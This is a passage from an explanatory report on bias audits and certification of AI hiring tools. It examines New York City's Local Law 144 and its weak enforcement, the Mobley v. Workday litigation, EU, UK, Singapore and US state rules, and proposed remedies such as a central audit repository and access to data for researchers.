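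National legislation is part of the delay. Germany's law implementing the Act has passed the Bundesrat, the upper house. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, welcomed the plan to concentrate market supervision in the Bundesnetzagentur and urged the government to build up the authority quickly.

Under the 2026 amendments, medical-device bodies and others like them may temporarily assess AI in the products they already cover if their existing approval included checks of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Biometric systems have no such arrangement. Their providers can avoid the notified body only by following harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications for the Act's technical requirements, and the only harmonised standard so far covers quality management. If the technical standards,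 the common specifications and the notified bodies are all still missing in December 2027, a company with a new system for identifying people by their faces will have no lawful way to sell it to private customers, which would put pressure on the EU to delay again.

### Britain and Singapore

In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, but thought both premature because the methods and standards were still developing. It decided to begin with individual auditors. A consortium including professional and standards bodies was to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a description of the skills auditors need, which could later support a professional certificate. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

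Starting with ethics and skills makes sense for bias audits, where the main problems are conflicts of interest and poor judgement about data. But the roadmap does not itself create a certificate or a register, and a voluntary code is unlikely to restrain the firms that most need it. AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors, at least lets the state remove a firm from its register.

Singapore has adopted ISO/IEC 42006 as a national standard, *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (Singapore Standards, 2025). It applies to bodies that certify management systems, not to testers that run a model and measure its results. Accreditors normally assess testing laboratories of any kind against ISO/IEC 17025. A company could therefore be accredited to certify how Larkfield's vendor manages AI without having shown that it can calculate an impact ratio.

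### How many companies have certificates

Large technology companies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 quickly. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, five months before Workday. These companies already had staff who handled security certificates, and many of their business customers ask for such certificates. Their adoption of the standard is good evidence of demand for a recognised credential, but not that certified companies' products are less biased.

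The product schemes are newer or attract fewer applicants. According to the FIDO Alliance, iProov was the first company to complete the alliance's face verification programme, and Aware followed after BixeLab joined as a laboratory. The alliance's *Face Verification* promotes the programme as the industry's only certification for face verification.

### Whether certificates mislead buyers

IEEE tells applicants that its mark will build trust and set their products apart from competitors', and ISO promises that certification will increase customers' confidence. That confidence is misplaced if the certificate covers less than customers think. Harver's summary of its New York audit could likewise lead readers to think the audit covered more than it did.

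Experience with website privacy seals suggests that lax certification can be worse than useless, and that stricter certification can avoid the problem. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal with those that did not. Sites with the seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman argued that this was because the requirements were easy to meet and companies with something to hide had more reason to apply. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a hospital buying software can ask more questions than someone shopping online.

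Certificates could help the many buyers who cannot investigate a product themselves. A small clinic without a statistician could at least use them to exclude vendors who have never considered bias. IEEE similarly argues that smaller developers often lack the ethics expertise of large ones. Published criteria give smaller companies something to work from, although the cost of certification may still favour their larger competitors.

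The argument is strongest for FIDO's certificate, which depends on an outsider's measurements for different groups, and weaker for ISO/IEC 42001. The clinic could reasonably require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a condition of bidding, as it might require insurance, but should not give a vendor extra credit for it when judging whether Larkfield is biased.

Certifiers could reduce the confusion by putting more information on the certificate. A certificate for Larkfield could state the version examined, the groups compared, the lowest impact ratio and who calculated it. If nobody had calculated one, it could say so.

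## What happens after an audit

After Larkfield's audit, Local Law 144 requires the hospital only to publish the figures. Any further action depends on whether an applicant notices a problem and complains, or whether DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, looks for problems itself. In the law's first two years, few applicants complained and the department seldom checked for problems on its own.

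### How many employers publish an audit

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling candidates about an automated tool from 13 (3%), according to *Null Compliance*.

Gerchick and colleagues later tried to collect every published audit, and by early November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), or roughly ten companies. They contrast this with an industry report's finding that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use hiring software. The gap overstates the problem, because some of that software only keeps track of applications and not every large company recruits in New York City. Even so, more than ten of these companies very likely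 use a tool the law was meant to cover.

Some employers may have given up their tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some to avoid automated screening altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. Their applicants are not necessarily better off. No law makes employers publish selection rates for human recruiters, so nobody can tell whether the people who replaced the software are fairer.

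### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not required to publish one. *Null Compliance* is named after this uncertainty, and the term does not imply that the employer did anything wrong. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate the share that do not.

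The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing. Under the city's rules, they have different legal consequences.

| Reason for finding nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
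| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends notices to candidates by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has put the audit or notice somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

Suppose two hospitals use the same version of Larkfield. One gives Larkfield's score more weight than any other factor, so it must publish an audit. The other says it gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's opinion, so it does not have to. A nurse who applies to both cannot check how the second hospital really uses the score.

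New York City's original proposal covered most automated hiring tools, but the final rules were narrower, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said that many employers consider themselves exempt because their tool does not fully replace human decisions. That argument alone is not enough, since the law also covers tools that "substantially assist" a decision. But an employer can usually find a stronger argument in the city's definition, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge it.

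Publishing an audit can also be riskier for an employer than not publishing it. A low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish one. A large discrimination case could cost far more than the fine for not publishing. At $1,500 a day, that fine could reach $547,500 a year for a continuing violation, although the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job counts separately.

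*Null Compliance* suggests that this may be why nearly all the audits its investigators found reported ratios above 0.8. In the larger collection, however, about half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Some employers evidently do publish poor results, but nobody knows how many withhold them.

### What applicants can do with the figures

Local Law 144 is supposed to work partly through applicants' choices. A nurse who sees that Larkfield has a ratio of 0.6 for women could apply elsewhere, and the hospital might then demand a fairer tool. Applying elsewhere is hard for someone who needs a job. *Null Compliance* found that the audits were of limited use to ordinary job seekers because they were hard to find and understand.

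The hospital must also tell candidates how to request another selection process, but it does not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.

Employers have to post only their most recent audit, so they can replace each year's report with the next at the same web address. If Larkfield's ratio for women was 0.72 last year and is 0.85 now, a reader will see only the second figure. The improvement might come from a better model or from a change in the records the vendor chose to include, but an outsider without the earlier report would have no reason to ask which.

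### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its bias audit law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published on 2 December 2025, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had not set up an effective system for enforcing it.

State auditors called the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of these calls, which never reached the department, DLA Piper notes. It told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's records did not list most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

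Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about these tools in the two years. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had mentioned the low number to the City Council in June 2025. Given the results of the test calls, a low number is very weak evidence of how many employers comply.

The state's auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Some of these may not be actual violations, and one company could account for several, but the findings show that the department's check was superficial. Its staff had not used their own Enforcement Workbook or consulted the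 city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The choice of companies makes the result worse. DCWP took the 32 from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, so it was checking employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them. Reviewing employers with no audit would have been harder, but the public knows least about those employers.

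Six months earlier, Mayuga (2025) had explained part of the problem in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*. She told the Council that her department, DCWP, was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law, so it had concentrated on educating employers. Lack of expertise is a reasonable excuse for not recalculating impact ratios, but staff don't need to know about AI to answer the telephone or follow a workbook.

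*Null Compliance* had partly blamed the law for the weak enforcement, saying it gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could act on its own initiative but rarely did. DCWP's review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller's conclusion that it could, since no complaint had prompted the review.

In its reply to the audit, DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to study why so few people complain, to develop ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. DCWP also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the small number of violations it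 has found is weak evidence of compliance because the department does not look for violations.

### What the city has changed in 2026

The largest change is in the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of the year. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The law firm expects more investigations that rely on data and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine has emphasised enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

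These changes address Mayuga's complaint about resources, and a research division could recalculate a published ratio or compare audits from the same vendor. But hiring tools are only one of several priorities, and the initiatives WilmerHale describes mostly concern prices, hidden fees, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots.

Employers' duties have changed much less. In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the original rule and had no collection of audits. It listed a missing audit, summary or notice as things people can report. To report one, an applicant must first find out that the employer used a tool.

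New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but it places no duty on private employers.

In May 2026, Council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. The office would take complaints about AI in hiring, housing and credit, and recommend enforcement. This would help with the misrouted calls, but the office could not impose penalties itself and would still rely heavily on people knowing that an algorithm had affected them.

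Another bill, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or use an AI system. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, opposed it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association. He argued that it amounted to advance approval and would cover low-risk software. The objection is sound for a tool that schedules interviews, but much weaker for one that rejects applicants. Tomkowitz suggested limiting the obligations to high-risk uses, though he wanted assessments and documentation instead of mandatory approval.

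### What an audit is worth in a legal claim

DCWP told auditors in 2023 that it refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A rejected nurse could give the commission Larkfield's published ratio as evidence of a disparity. The ratio would be stronger evidence if it were based on the hospital's own applicants rather than on records the vendor pooled from many employers.

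A good ratio would not protect the hospital either. California's SB 813, the law on state-designated auditors, describes an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim, so a court may consider the audit but must still decide the case on all the evidence. An employer sued over Larkfield could point to a ratio of 0.95, and the applicant could reply that the audit did not cover her job or her disability.

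Letting courts consider an audit without being bound by it is a sensible compromise. If courts had to accept the result, employers would look for the most lenient auditor. Employers would also have less reason to pay for a thorough audit if courts ignored it.

### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American case about hiring software shows how hard it can be to get a company's bias tests into evidence. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 the court allowed him to argue that Workday, though only a vendor, had acted as the employers' agent. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination part of the case.

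In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the applicants asked Workday for the records of group membership it had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this.

They also asked for the company's internal bias tests. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

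The same order prevented the applicants from obtaining employers' applicant records through Workday. Under Workday's contracts, customers own their data, so the court found that the company did not control it, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The applicants could ask the employers directly, but there are hundreds.

If lawyers for Larkfield's vendor commission a bias test and restrict who sees it, a court may never see a bad result. The vendor would usually lose that protection if it later relied on the test to defend itself, so it could not expect to disclose only the favorable results. An audit summary under Local Law 144, however, is public from the start, which gives vendors a reason to test privately first. Private testing is useful if vendors fix the problems they find, but they could also misuse it to choose which records go into the public audit.

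The case has nevertheless continued. On 22 June Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because the applicants allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California. The ruling, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, decides only that the claims may proceed.

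In November Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

- Employers, and not Workday, decide whom to reject.
- The challenged features came from two different companies, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of those who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that the features ever scored them.
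- Applicants describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained does not include it.

The argument about who was scored is serious, because the court defined the group as people whom the features had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened". The comparison of employers is weaker. Most job applications fail, so applicants would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software made older people's chances much worse. Only selection rates by age could show whether it did, and the lack of age data does not show that the tools treat older applicants equally.

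A New York audit would not have filled the gap, because it does not have to cover age. An employer could publish a perfect audit of a Workday feature without measuring the feature's effect on anyone over 40. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

### The federal retreat

In April 2024, federal agencies still treated hiring algorithms as an enforcement matter. They stated in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that existing laws applied to automated systems as they did to any other practice. They named unrepresentative data, opaque models and designs based on wrong assumptions about users as possible sources of discrimination.

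A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it began applying that law to hiring technology, calls the policy an attack on a foundational civil rights protection. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued its opinion against the Uniform Guidelines.

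A published ratio of 0.5 for Larkfield is therefore unlikely to prompt a federal investigation now, unless other evidence suggests that the hospital intended to discriminate. The nurse can still sue under Title VII, but she would have to find a lawyer, obtain the hospital's records and pay for a statistician, all of which the EEOC could once have done for her. This makes a public audit more valuable to her, although it is only a starting point for a case.

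### What states require instead

State law has kept more of the old approach. New York State now lets applicants bring a claim based on a practice's effect alone. Several other states regulate hiring tools without requiring an independent audit.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also give notice that they use AI, but the state has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Employers can hardly tell whether they are complying with the ban unless they measure selection rates, but nobody outside the company has to check those measurements.

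In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules confirming that an employer can break state law by using a tool that has a discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The rules do not require an independent audit.

California's employment regulations have covered automated tools since October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Evidence about bias testing can count in a discrimination case, including the quality of the testing, how recent it was, and how the employer responded to the results. Hiring an auditor is optional, as in SB 813.

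The AI Act that Colorado's legislature passed in 2024 required employers to assess high-risk systems for discrimination every year but let them do the assessments themselves. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

Connecticut's new law, SB5, borrows from Local Law 144 but omits the audit requirement. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants the name and purpose of the tool, what data it analyses and where the data comes from. Cunningham and Witt add that an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the tool, though courts may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias.

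These laws give employers a reason to test their systems, because they can lose a case over the result. New York City's Local Law 144 lacks that incentive and makes employers publish a result that may have no consequences. An applicant would benefit from both publication and legal liability.

### Remedies compared

Proposals to improve audit laws deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
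|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | Employers could not avoid an audit by saying that recruiters have the final word | Whether the figures are reliable |
| Central repository | Anyone could count the audits and see earlier results | Employers that never submit one |
| Fixed format | Readers could compare employers, jobs and years | Omissions from the underlying records |
| Duty to act on results | Employers could not publish a low ratio and carry on | The temptation to produce a better figure |
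| Access for researchers | Outsiders could check the figures against the records | Follow-up, if no one has to respond to their findings |
| Right to sue | Enforcement would not depend on one city department | The difficulty of knowing that an employer used a tool |

Widening the law's scope should come first, because the other changes do little for applicants whose employers never commission an audit. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, bills in the state legislature would cover tools even when human managers play the main part in the decision, and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Local Law 144 places duties only on employers and employment agencies, but including vendors makes sense because they usually hold the model and the training data.

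A simpler change would be to make every employer that uses scoring software file a short statement that either attaches an audit or explains why the law does not apply. If the hospital claimed that Larkfield's score was one factor among several, DCWP could ask it to show this, and could punish a false statement much more easily than it could punish an employer for saying nothing.

A repository and a fixed format for audit reports would be the cheapest reforms. DCWP could ask employers to submit a data file with the same columns each year: the job, the version of the tool, the number of applicants, the selection rate and the number with no recorded sex or race. It might not need a new law to require a fuller report, because New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* defines a bias audit as including, but not limited to, tests for disparate impact. A repository would also have given the department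 a better list to check than the 32 companies it took from other people's research.

The duty to act is the most important remedy for applicants and the hardest to design. A fixed minimum ratio would be simple, but it would punish small employers for chance results and give everyone a stronger motive to manipulate the data. The monitor of Upstart's lending model used a better approach, in which a low ratio led to a search for a less discriminatory alternative that was about as accurate. The hospital could do the same with Larkfield, and publish what it tried and why it kept or changed the tool.

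Employers would need to be careful about when they change a selection process. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a promotion test after seeing that white candidates had done better, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. The hospital would face less legal risk by removing the deduction for career breaks before the next round of applications than by reordering a list of nurses who had already applied.

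Giving researchers access to the data would make the other reforms harder to evade. A university team could take a sample of audits, obtain the applicant records under a confidentiality agreement and recalculate the ratios. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms. For hiring, the city would have to protect applicants' privacy and compel both vendors and employers to cooperate, since non-disclosure agreements have blocked even auditors hired by employers. Checking 20 audits a year would cost far less than repeating them all, and no employer would know in advance whether its audit would be checked.
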